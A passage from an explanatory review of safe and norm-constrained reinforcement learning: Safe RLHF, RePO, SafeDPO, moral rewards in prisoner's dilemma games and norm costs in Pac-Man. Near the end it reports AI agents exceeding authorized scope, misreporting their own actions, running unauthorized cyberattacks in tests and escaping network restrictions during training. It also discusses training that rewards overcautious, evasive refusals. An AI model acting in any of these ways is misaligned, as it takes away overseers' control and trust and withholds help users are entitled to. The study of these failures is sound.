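RLHF has three stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate examples of good responses to instructions. In the second, it writes several responses to the same prompt, and people compare them in pairs and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score R that predicts these choices. It uses the same comparison formula as Peschl and colleagues, so the predicted chance that people choose a response depends on how much higher it scores than the other.

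In the last stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores each finished one, and an algorithm such as PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty with strength β keeps the model close to its starting point. If a token has become ten times as likely as it was before this stage, the model loses β ln 10, or about 2.3β, in reward each time it uses that token. Without the penalty, the model could drift into odd text that the reward model overrates.

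### One score for two questions

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, give the example of someone who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other gives a full, well-organized answer. The full answer is more helpful and the refusal is less harmful, so annotators choosing the better response overall must decide how much each quality counts. If half of them pick each response, the reward model learns that the two are equally good.

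Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare responses for helpfulness, harmlessness, and overall quality. The workers agreed with one another 69% of the time about helpfulness and 67% about harmlessness, but only 62% about which response was better overall. The difference is modest, though it is larger relative to the 50% agreement expected if people chose at random. A model trained on the overall judgments became clearly more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than it did with the method Dai and colleagues propose.

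### A cost model with a zero point

In Safe RLHF, annotators first label each response as safe or unsafe, then rank each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, which include violence, privacy violations, animal abuse and "controversial topics, politics". This list and the 70 annotators who applied it determine much of what the model learns to treat as harmful.

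The helpfulness rankings train the reward model as usual. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, which gives more harmful responses a higher score C. Rankings alone can't tell the cost model where harm begins, because adding 100 to every score would leave all the comparisons unchanged. The safety labels fix this. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful response, training minimizes:

$$-\ln\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(s_1C(y_1)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(s_2C(y_2)\big)$$

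Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and s is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term trains the model to rank responses. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe ones below it, as if the annotators had compared each response with an imaginary one on the border between safe and unsafe. A cost of 2 then means that the model gives the response an 88% probability of being unsafe, and a cost of −2 means 12%.

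Dai and colleagues would have liked to maximize reward while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. They considered this too hard for reinforcement learning and limited the average instead, which gives a constrained Markov decision process:

$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C=\mathbb{E}[C]+d\le 0$$

The designer can use a positive d to demand an average some distance below zero.

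### Two updates of the multiplier

As in other problems of this kind, a Lagrange multiplier λ turns the limit into a price, and the language model learns to maximize R − λC. (The algorithm also divides by 1 + λ, which keeps the training steps a similar size and doesn't affect which response is better.) After each step, it adjusts the price using a moving average of recent costs:

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}}=\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,J_C$$

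Suppose λ starts at 1, α is 0.1 and d is 0. The model's recent responses have an average cost of 2, which is above the limit. The update gives ln λ = 0 + 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2, which raises λ to 1.22. The model's responses then become more cautious, and their average cost falls to −1. The next update gives ln λ = 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.22 × 1 = 0.078, which lowers λ to 1.08.

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses. A harmful answer has a reward of 4.4 and a cost of 2, while a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2.

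| Stage | λ | Harmful answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| After an average cost of 2 | 1.22 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| After an average cost of −1 | 1.08 | 2.24 | 2.16 |

The first update makes the refusal the better response. The second makes the harmful answer better again, although the prompt is the same, because the model's other responses were safe enough that the penalty for harm fell.

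### What Safe RLHF achieved in 2023

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that had learned to follow instructions but still gave many harmful responses. They ran the whole procedure three times. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that still led to harmful responses and added those prompts to the training data.

On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also compared the models' responses directly, and Dai and colleagues converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The final model gained 364 points over Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, judges would prefer its response to Alpaca's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

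They also trained models with a fixed weight on cost, trying seven values between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness too strongly, and weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness. The models with weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still improved less than the Safe RLHF model. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should have much the same best policy, so the moving multiplier's advantage probably comes from its effect during training. A weight between those tested might also have done better. The multiplier at least saves the designer from searching for that weight, as Neufeld and colleagues had to do with their first restraining bolts.

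The limit on harm may have reduced helpfulness, even though the model trained with Safe RLHF was more helpful than Alpaca. Alpaca had received no training on human preferences, so almost any such training would have made it more helpful. Measuring the limit's effect on helpfulness would require comparing the Safe RLHF model with one trained for helpfulness alone.

### When safe responses pay for harmful ones

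In the park example, a limit of zero would have kept the agent off the flowers on every trip, because no trip can have a negative cost. The cost model in Safe RLHF also gives negative scores, which can offset positive ones, so even a limit of zero permits harm.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies the limit even though the second response is harmful. They also trained a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average made it no safer.

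Their method, RePO, replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging. The two responses now have costs of 0 and 5, so the average is 2.5, and it reaches zero only if the model produces no harmful responses. The penalty weight rises as long as any harmful responses remain, up to a maximum set by the designer, and never falls. RePO trains safe responses for helpfulness alone and applies the penalty only to unsafe ones.

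This also removes a reason for excessive caution. Suppose a useful answer to a harmless question has a reward of 3 and a cost of −2, while an evasive answer has a reward of −1 and a cost of −10. With λ = 1, the useful answer scores 5 under Safe RLHF and the evasive one scores 9, because extra safety raises the score even when an answer is already safe. Under RePO, extra safety adds nothing, so they score 3 and −1.

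Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, another method that limits the average:

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe by the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
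| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF stayed well within the limit on harm on average, but 23% of its responses exceeded it. RePO reduced this share to under 9%.

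The last two columns also differ a great deal. The cost model that rated the responses was also used to train RePO, so its ratings of RePO are lenient. GPT-4, which was not used in the training, rated over a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe. Part of this gap arises because GPT-4 rated responses to a mostly different set of prompts. But the order of the methods also depends on which model rates them. For Alpaca, the cost model rates Safe RLHF as safer than SACPO, while GPT-4 rates it as less safe.

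### Guarantees and shortcuts

Later methods change either the limit or the training procedure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the finished model meets its limit. The paper uses the Seldonian framework, which lets a designer require the model to meet the limit with a chosen probability.

Such a requirement is stricter because a model can fail it even when its average test cost is below zero. Suppose 100 test responses have an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 5. The standard error is 0.5, so the true average could easily be above zero, and a designer who wants 95% confidence can't accept the model. With 400 responses and the same average and standard deviation, the standard error is 0.25 and the 95% upper bound is about −0.09, so the model passes. But a guarantee about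 the average still allows safety compensation. If half the responses have a cost of −10 and half have a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, and more testing only makes the designer surer of that average.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarizes RAD, a 2026 method that compares the whole distribution of a model's costs with that of a reference. In the simplest version, the trained model may not exceed any given cost more often than the reference does. A model that offset a few terrible responses with many very safe ones would fail this test, unless the reference had as many terrible responses.

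Other researchers want to avoid the heavy computation of reinforcement learning. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for using a lot of memory and computation, because it has to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of responses. It makes the preferred response more likely and the other one less likely, relative to the starting model. This training doesn't require generating and scoring new responses.

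SafeDPO adds safety by editing the preference data. As *BSO* (2026) describes it, whenever annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, the method swaps the two so that the safe response is always preferred. In the serial killer example, the refusal becomes the preferred response. If both responses are safe, the more helpful one is still preferred. This is a form of lexicographic selection that ranks safety above helpfulness, and it needs no weight or multiplier. However, it ignores how harmful an unsafe response is, and swapping can't help when both responses in a pair are unsafe.

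SACPO trains for helpfulness first and then for safety, so it still needs several stages. Some other direct methods need reward and cost models to prepare their training data, which reduces the saving. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* presents a method that applies the trade-off between reward and cost after training, while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights. The designer can then adjust the trade-off without retraining, as Mujtaba and colleagues could when they steered their game-playing agents.

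### What safety training costs

By the reward scores that Peng and colleagues report, Safe RLHF made both starting models less helpful. The scores also give an idea of the size of the loss, since under the comparison formula a response that scores 0.71 lower than another wins 33% of the time, and one that scores 1.20 lower wins 23% of the time.

Dai and colleagues had found a large gain from the same starting model, and their judges included people. In Peng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 also preferred the Safe RLHF responses to Alpaca's, by 51% to 9%, with the rest undecided. The disagreement may come from the prompts, or from a reward model that produces higher scores for complying with requests that a judge would rather see refused. An average helpfulness score is therefore a poor measure of the training's drawbacks if the prompts include many harmful requests, since the training was supposed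 to remove some of the lost helpfulness.

The simpler explanation for SACPO's large gain on Llama is that the trained model gave up little for safety. Its average cost was still 4.12, above the limit. RePO met the limit and improved helpfulness slightly on Llama and more on Alpaca. This suggests that part of the helpfulness lost under Safe RLHF was due to how it imposed the limit, since rewarding safe responses for becoming even safer favours evasive answers.

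Direct methods can have a different drawback. In *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), DPO alone improved safety but made the text worse, while imitating a safer model's responses kept the text fluent but added little safety. The paper therefore uses both in turn. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute some of DPO's weakness to overfitting, which occurs because the model learns more from one response in a pair than from the other. They adjust how strongly training acts on each response and report better safety, with general abilities competitive with those of other methods. This comparison doesn't show how much general ability the model loses in safety training, because the other methods may reduce it too.

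Safety training can make a language model worse at reasoning or make it refuse harmless requests, and these effects require separate tests. A model may solve fewer math problems after training without refusing any of them, or it may refuse to explain how to kill a computer process but still solve math problems as well as before. A reward model's average score mixes both effects with ordinary differences in style. To separate them, a researcher would have to give the model the same problems before and after training, and count refusals on harmless questions that sound dangerous.

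### Explicit moral rewards in matrix games

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, object that RLHF leaves the values a model learns implicit and dependent on who the annotators were. They instead trained a language model on moral rewards written as formulas, much as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues did with grid-world agents.

The training game was the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns 1 point more than cooperating in a round, whatever the other player does.

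The model was Gemma2-2b-it, with about two billion parameters. The prompt contained the payoffs and the previous round, and asked for one of two neutral labels, "action1" or "action2", so that the model couldn't simply repeat what it had read about the prisoner's dilemma. Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards:

- The game reward is the player's own points.
- The deontological reward is −3 for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
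- The utilitarian reward is the two players' points added together.
- The combined reward is the player's own points minus 3 for breaking the deontological norm.

Any other output lost 6 points. The researchers trained each model with PPO for 1,000 episodes and repeated every experiment with five random seeds. In the main experiments, the opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the model's previous move.

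The model learned to defect with the game reward, but with the deontological reward it almost entirely stopped defecting against cooperators. It also learned to cooperate with defectors, although defecting against them would have earned the same reward. The utilitarian model learned to cooperate too. With the combined reward, the model cooperated about half the time overall but avoided breaking the norm. The penalty of 3 easily outweighs the single point gained by defecting, so this game is a mild test of whether a norm can compete with a task reward.

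Tennant and colleagues also tried to reform selfish models. They trained the models for 500 episodes on the game reward, then for another 500 on a moral reward. The models became more cooperative, but not as much as those trained on moral rewards from the start. In one part of the paper, they describe the reformed models as similar to the purely moral ones in tests after training, but in another they describe them as falling further short of the moral ideal.

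### How far the lesson transferred

After training, the models played four other games against a random opponent, with the new labels "action3" and "action4". The deontological model still almost never defected against a cooperator. The utilitarian model cooperated nearly all the time, which isn't always what its reward would favour. The table gives the two players' combined points in each game, and the average for an agent that always cooperates with a random opponent:

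| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Average if the agent always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

In Defective Coordination, an agent that always defected would average 4, four times as much as one that always cooperated. Relative to the best total in each game, constant cooperation scores highest in Chicken and lowest in Defective Coordination. Tennant and colleagues found the same pattern in the model's results, so the model had probably learned to cooperate without learning to work out what benefits both players.

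Some tests suggest that it had learned even less. When the researchers kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, the selfish model looked very moral and the moral models looked worse, because each kept choosing the label it had learned to choose. Reversing the rows and columns of the payoff table also made the selfish models look more cooperative than the moral ones. With new labels in the usual order, a model could do well by treating the first label as "cooperate". In prompts without payoffs, such as one about cleaning a shared house, the models' choices were closer to random but still leaned in the direction of their training.

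*MoralReason* (2025) similarly argues that the test games resemble the training game too closely to prove that the model generalizes. It also objects that the method rewards only the final choice, so nobody can see how the model reached it.

According to *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), earlier studies found that moral training can encourage cooperation but leave a model open to exploitation by selfish agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that always cooperates gets nothing against one that always defects, while its opponent gets 4 points a round. The deontological norm permits retaliation, so it offers some protection if the model does retaliate.

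The prompts in these games also told the model to aim for the highest possible score, so the moral models had learned to put a norm above the user's instruction. This is desirable when the instruction is to exploit someone but could be a nuisance with other instructions.

### From grids to open-ended text

Designers of language models choose between much the same approaches as in the small worlds, and these approaches have some of the same weaknesses. For example, a model can earn reward for extra safety that nobody needs, much as the agent in the park could earn a bonus by pacing up and down the gravel.

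The supervisor in Pac-Man had a rule against eating ghosts, which a designer could read, delete or replace with a version that allowed an exception. A cost model has no such rule and scores responses based on what it learned from labels. To permit one kind of response that it now rates as harmful, developers have to collect new labels and train it again, and they can't be sure that the change won't affect other responses. The scores can also be wrong, so a response within the limit may still be harmful. Dai and colleagues' final cost model, trained on data from all three rounds, correctly classified 86% of responses as safe or unsafe.

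Researchers could also count eaten ghosts exactly, while judges of text disagree about what counts as harm. An agent in a small grid can visit every state many times, but a language model nearly always acts in a state it has never seen. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible responses of ten tokens. The guarantees that Neufeld and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved for exact Q-values don't apply here. Exceptions are also harder to check, because a user can claim that a request is for a novel, whereas norm avoidance requires the agent to bring about the exception itself.

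### Agents that exceed their instructions

Language models increasingly use software tools to carry out long tasks as well as write text. The limits on these agents often depend on what a particular user has authorized. The same command to delete a file may be helpful in one project and a violation in another, so a score for harmful text can't distinguish the two cases without the history of permissions.

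In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, internal tests had found that the model sometimes went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back and didn't always report accurately what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was also less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance staying in scope with pushing through obstacles.

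This trade-off resembles the one between helpfulness and harmlessness, because an agent that asks permission at every step is safe but not very useful. OpenAI still has to investigate what caused the regression, so nobody can yet attribute it to a particular training method.

The UK's AI Security Institute had tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorized attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which was tested less. The tests ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognized that it was in a simulation.

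In some runs, the model attacked after being told that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, because it judged the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden. A clearer rule would probably not have been enough in those runs, since the model had already identified the limit correctly.

Monitoring can catch some violations that training doesn't prevent. On 20 September, another OpenAI model that was supposed to work offline got past its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. This alarm came after the model had broken the limit, whereas the filters in Pac-Man checked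 each move before the agent made it.

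## What obeying norms cost in task reward

The experiments use different units and baselines to measure how much task reward an agent loses by obeying a norm. The table lists a main test of each method, with a dash where a figure is missing or not comparable.

| Experiment | Norm | How the designers imposed it | Task reward without → with the norm | Remaining violations | Source of the moral data |
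|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Lin, Grab a Milk | Comfort crying babies, avoid quiet ones | Shaping reward | – (charts only) | – (charts only) | Random walks that followed the researchers' rules |
| Noothigattu and colleagues, Pac-Man | Don't eat ghosts | Reward inferred from demonstrations | 1,676 → 1,269 (two separate policies) | 0.03 ghosts per game | An agent trained with a 1,000-point penalty |
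| Scobee and Sastry, 9-by-9 grid | Hidden forbidden cells, moves and areas | Constraints inferred from demonstrations | – (tested which constraints the method found) | – | Simulated demonstrations |
| Neufeld and colleagues, Pac-Man | Don't eat ghosts | Filter on a trained policy | 1,608 → 1,210 | 0.043 ghosts per game | Written rules |
| Neufeld, small Pac-Man maze | Don't eat the ghost | Training on the logic's verdicts | 442 → 434 | 0.142 ghosts per game | Written rules |
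| Neufeld, larger maze | Don't eat ghosts | Training on the logic's verdicts | 1,546 → 1,228 | 0.034 ghosts per game | Written rules |
| Neufeld and colleagues, Pac-Man with deep learning | Don't eat ghosts | Restraining bolt | 1,490 → 869 | 0.009 ghosts per game | Written rules |
| *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Taxi-A | Traffic rules with exceptions | Violations ranked above task reward | – → 77 | 0 | Written arguments |
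| Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, civility game | Don't hit anyone with garbage, use the bin | Weighted moral reward | 4.67 → 0.59 (discounted) | 0 | The researchers' moral reward |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, text games | Don't harm others | Judge lowers the Q-values of flagged commands | 3.7% → 3.6% of remaining points | Harm score of 1.90, down from 3.13 | Everyday scenarios labelled right or wrong |
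| Dai and colleagues, language model | Avoid 14 kinds of harm | Limit on average cost | – (no model trained for helpfulness alone) | 2.45% of responses | Labels from 70 annotators |

The losses range from almost nothing to nearly 90%, but they aren't a ranking of the methods. Even among the Pac-Man rows, which use nearly the same norm, the loss ranges from 2% to 42%.

### Three kinds of loss

An agent that obeys a norm gives up any reward the forbidden act would have earned. It may also lose reward by taking a longer route or avoiding permitted acts that look risky. Imperfect training also keeps agents below the best possible score, and the shortfall can differ with and without the norm. In the park, trampling flowers earned no reward and the Q-values were exact, so the detour accounted for the entire loss of 4 in reward.

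Noothigattu and colleagues report enough figures to calculate part of the reward lost by obeying a norm in Pac-Man. Banning the agent from eating ghosts lowers the upper bound on the score from 2,170 to 1,370. The 800-point difference is exactly what the ghosts are worth, so detours don't lower the upper bound any further.

The trained policies differ by only about half as much:

$$\underbrace{1676-1269}_{407}=\underbrace{2170-1370}_{800}-\underbrace{(2170-1676)}_{494}+\underbrace{(1370-1269)}_{101}$$

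The reward-seeking policy reaches 77% of its bound, while the constrained policy reaches 93% of its own. The reward-seeking policy had more to learn because it had to clear the maze and also catch ghosts before they recovered.

The difference of 407 therefore understates how much reward a perfect player would lose under the ban. If better training had raised the reward-seeking policy's average to 2,100, the apparent loss from the norm would have roughly doubled, to about 831, with no change in how the constrained policy played.

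Not all of the 494 and 101 points are due to poor learning. The bounds assume that Pac-Man never has to wait for a ghost or run from one, so even a perfect player would usually score less. The policies' different training rewards also affect these figures.

### Separating ghosts from wins

Neufeld's papers report both the number of ghosts eaten and the share of games won, so we can divide the change in score further. The agent misses out on 200 points for each ghost it doesn't eat. A win adds 500 points and a defeat subtracts 500, so winning instead of losing raises the score by 1,000. The calculation below assumes that the agent lost every game it didn't win. The last column shows the rest of the change in score, which comes mainly from dots and the penalty for each step.

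| Comparison with the agent that had no norm | Change in score | From uneaten ghosts | From wins and defeats | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, trained on the norm | −8 | −142 | +135 | −1 |
| Small maze, filter only | −416 | −170 | −219 | −27 |
| Larger maze, trained on the norm | −318 | −327 | +11 | −2 |
| Larger maze, filter only | −330 | −325 | +3 | −8 |
| Deep learning (DQN), restraining bolt | −621 | −741 | +89 | +31 |
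| Deep learning (PPO), restraining bolt | −660 | −728 | +41 | +27 |

In the larger maze, almost the entire loss comes from the ghost points the agent gave up. In Neufeld's small maze, the agent trained on the norm gave up 142 ghost points but gained 135 points from extra wins, so it seems to lose almost nothing. Those extra wins are another sign that the agent without a norm had not learned to play well. When Neufeld combined training with the filter, the scores taken at face value even imply that obeying the norm increased the reward.

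The filter-only agent lost 416 points in the same maze, with the same norm and ghost value. The vegan norm could therefore reduce the score in this maze by 8 or 416 points, depending on how the designer imposed it.

The agents in the deep-learning experiments by Neufeld and colleagues also won more often under the ban. This may be because chasing ghosts is dangerous, since a ghost can recover just as Pac-Man reaches it. But the DQN agent without a norm trained for 20 million steps and the vegan one for 2.5 million, so the difference in wins could also come from the unequal training.

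### Caution and poor learning in the same experiments

When a norm forbids eating only some ghosts, an agent may also avoid the ones it is allowed to eat. In one test, the norm allowed Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. Without norms, the agents ate about 1.8 ghosts of each colour per game. Under the norm, DQN still ate 1.9 blue ghosts and scored 1,214, while PPO ate only 0.7 and scored 963. PPO therefore lost about 217 points by eating fewer blue ghosts, in addition to the roughly 358 it lost by leaving the orange ghost alone.

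Neufeld and colleagues think PPO had trouble using the features it received to tell the ghosts apart. If so, the 217-point loss came from imperfect learning, though it looks like caution. An agent that avoided the blue ghost because chasing it might lead to the orange one would get the same score. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to retrain PPO with clearer features.

The "hungry" norm requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before his score reaches 100. Eating a ghost earns 200 points and the norm forbids nothing that earns points, so any loss in score comes from the detour. The agents scored 52 to 57 points less than without a norm and won slightly less often, probably because Pac-Man has to go for a capsule early, when a different order would have been safer or quicker.

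When the hungry norm was combined with the ban on eating ghosts, DQN averaged 44 points and PPO 909. Most of this 865-point gap must come from how well the two algorithms learned, because PPO obeyed the higher-ranked norm far more often and the extra ghosts it ate explain only about 190 points. The norms alone therefore don't explain DQN's loss of more than 1,400 points.

### How the environment sets the price

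The designers of a test largely determine how much reward an agent will lose by obeying a norm before any agent starts to learn. Suppose eating a ghost in Noothigattu's maze earned 20 points instead of 200. The upper bound on the score would be 1,450 without the ban on eating ghosts and 1,370 with it, so a perfect player would lose under 6%. At 2,000 points per ghost, the loss would be 85%, even though the norm and the route through the maze would be the same.

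The mazes also differ in how much of the score comes from ghosts. A ghost makes up a quarter of the 799 points available in the small maze. Ghosts make up 37% of the maximum in Noothigattu and colleagues' maze, and 45% of 1,795 in the deep-learning maze, which has only 55 dots. The average loss of 42% in that last maze is therefore close to what we would expect from the game's scoring, and it isn't evidence that restraining bolts lose more reward than other ways of enforcing a norm.

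Wu and Lin's Grab a Milk is at the other extreme. So many of its shortest routes avoid every quiet baby that, with almost any method, obeying this part of the norm would appear not to reduce task reward.

Obeying norms seems to have reduced reward only slightly in the text games, as in Grab a Milk, since the agent kept nearly all its points. But the agent never got far into the games, and the same norms could lower a stronger player's score much more.

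Another problem is that percentage losses depend on how the researchers count reward. In the civility game, a two-step detour to use the bin reduces the agent's discounted return from 4.67 to 0.59, a loss of 87%. Without discounting, the agent would earn 17 by throwing the garbage and 15 by using the bin, a loss of 12%.

### Sudden and gradual trade-offs

When a designer adds a weighted penalty to the task reward, the weight is the most task reward the agent will give up to avoid one violation. Suppose an agent has to cross ten parks, each with a flower bed, and each detour around a bed reduces its task reward by 4. The agent tramples all ten beds if the weight is below 4 and spares them all if it is above 4. If the detours instead reduce the reward by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, a weight of 3.5 makes the agent spare three beds and lose 6 in total, while a weight of 10.5 makes it spare all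 ten and lose 55. As the weight rises, the agent now spares the beds one at a time, and loses more reward for each bed than for the one before.

The Pac-Man orchestrator, whose behaviour flipped just below λ = 0.22, resembles the parks with identical detours.

Neufeld and colleagues trained new policies at penalties between 50 and 5,000 points. As the penalty rose, Pac-Man gradually ate fewer ghosts and scored less, until both numbers levelled off. Their search selected a penalty of 1,637, about eight times the 200 points for eating a ghost. Any penalty above 200 would be enough if Pac-Man only ate ghosts deliberately, but the ghosts move at random, so he can also eat one by accident. A larger penalty makes it worth giving up more points to reduce that risk. At 1,637, ignoring discounting, it is worth giving up about 70 points to avoid a 5% risk of eating a ghost.

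Part of the smoothness may come from averaging each result over five policies. If each policy changed abruptly at a slightly different penalty, the average would still change gradually. A designer who deploys only one of these policies could see a sudden change.

When an agent has several norms, enforcing their ranking more strictly can raise its score. One test ranked the "hungry" norm, which requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost in time, above the ban on eating orange ghosts. Giving this ranking more weight made Pac-Man slightly better at following the hungry norm and considerably worse at sparing orange ghosts. His score rose because the ban had kept him from earning points.

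### How good the evidence is

Vishwanath and colleagues searched for papers published before 4 January 2024, so their review doesn't cover the most recent experiments in the table. They give the number of papers they analysed as 62 in one place and 48 in another. They classify the test environments in ten papers as planning a route among conflicting goals or values, including two papers on vegan Pac-Man and four by the same team on the civility game. Only two papers use moderately sophisticated simulations, one of an electricity grid and one of a financial market.

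Resource sharing was the only kind of test that several teams had used, with examples ranging from foraging games on a grid to distributing water among communities. These tests usually measure whether a community can support all its members, rather than how much reward an agent loses by obeying norms. The two measures differ because an agent that shares its food may lose reward while the group as a whole gains.

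Comparing an ethical agent with one that has no ethics, as the review complains most papers do, is the right way to measure how much task reward an agent loses by obeying a norm, provided both agents are equally well trained. The small Pac-Man maze is an example of what happens when they aren't. The comparison is unsuitable for choosing a method, because any method that works at all will reduce violations relative to an agent that ignores the norm.

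Pac-Man has since come closer to being a shared benchmark. Hatschka and colleagues reran the supervisor's tests with their own version and changed almost nothing else, so the two sets of vegan scores can be compared. Most of the other Pac-Man results, though, come from different mazes, learning algorithms or amounts of training. Hatschka and colleagues also started every test game from the same position, so their tests don't show how their agent would do from another one.

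In the first nine rows of the table, the researchers wrote the norm themselves, even where the agent then learned it from "demonstrations". Vishwanath and colleagues warn of such "anecdotal ethics", meaning methods built around their developers' moral judgments. The researchers also chose how much reward the forbidden act would earn. The reward lost by obeying the norm therefore depends on both choices, and nothing ties either to a real situation. Experiments with language models use more human judgments, but the baselines for their helpfulness scores have a similar problem.

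### Testing whether good behaviour lasts

Ghasemi and Crowley also argue that designers who write ethics as rules have to anticipate every situation, so the rules fail when circumstances are ambiguous or change. They add that an agent held back by a filter acquires no lasting habits, and that putting ethics into a single reward hides conflicts between values and encourages the agent to exploit it. The Pac-Man that waited beside a forbidden capsule fits their criticism of rules, and the taxi that waited for evening fits their criticism of single rewards.

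They propose virtue ethics as an alternative, which judges an agent by stable dispositions such as honesty or fairness. Testing for such dispositions would mean changing the incentives or replacing the other agents, then measuring whether the good behaviour persists. Most experiments in the table keep the training rewards, so they don't test this. Alcaraz came close to such a test by accident, when a small change in the taxi's task reward made it exploit an exception.

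One method they recommend, affinity-based reinforcement learning, starts from a template of virtuous behaviour that gives a probability for each action. The agent loses reward in proportion to the squared difference between its own probabilities and the template's. Suppose the template takes the gravel path in the park 90% of the time. If p is the agent's probability of taking the gravel, it maximizes:

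$$16-4p-\lambda\,(p-0.9)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.9-\frac{2}{\lambda}$$

This formula holds when λ is large enough to keep p above zero. At λ = 20, the agent takes the gravel 80% of the time when the shortcut through the flower bed saves 4 points, and 70% of the time when it saves 8. With the same change in incentives, an agent with a fixed penalty of 5 points per crossing would go from always obeying to never obeying. The template therefore makes behaviour more stable when incentives change, but it leads to some violations even when the shortcut saves little.

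The method is also open to the criticism of single rewards, since it subtracts the deviation from the task reward with a weight that someone has to choose. Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether agents can avoid reducing all ethical guidance to one number, and suggest that this may be a limitation of standard reinforcement learning. They also propose a conceptual framework, with no experiments, that first filters out forbidden actions and then chooses between a virtuous policy and one that maximizes good outcomes, much like the Pac-Man supervisor and orchestrator combined.

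Their proposal is easiest to test in small worlds. Neufeld and colleagues chose Pac-Man because its rules are clear and researchers can isolate and change each part of the game. For example, a researcher can double only the value of a ghost and count how many more ghosts the agent eats. The best possible score is often known or bounded, so poor learning is easier to recognize. On a real road, a researcher could rarely change one incentive at a time, and nobody would know the best possible score. The points an agent loses in a maze are little help in estimating what a traffic rule would cost a delivery company. But the maze can show whether an agent starts eating ghosts as soon as they are worth more, and a delivery robot would also need to keep following its rules when breaking them earns more reward.
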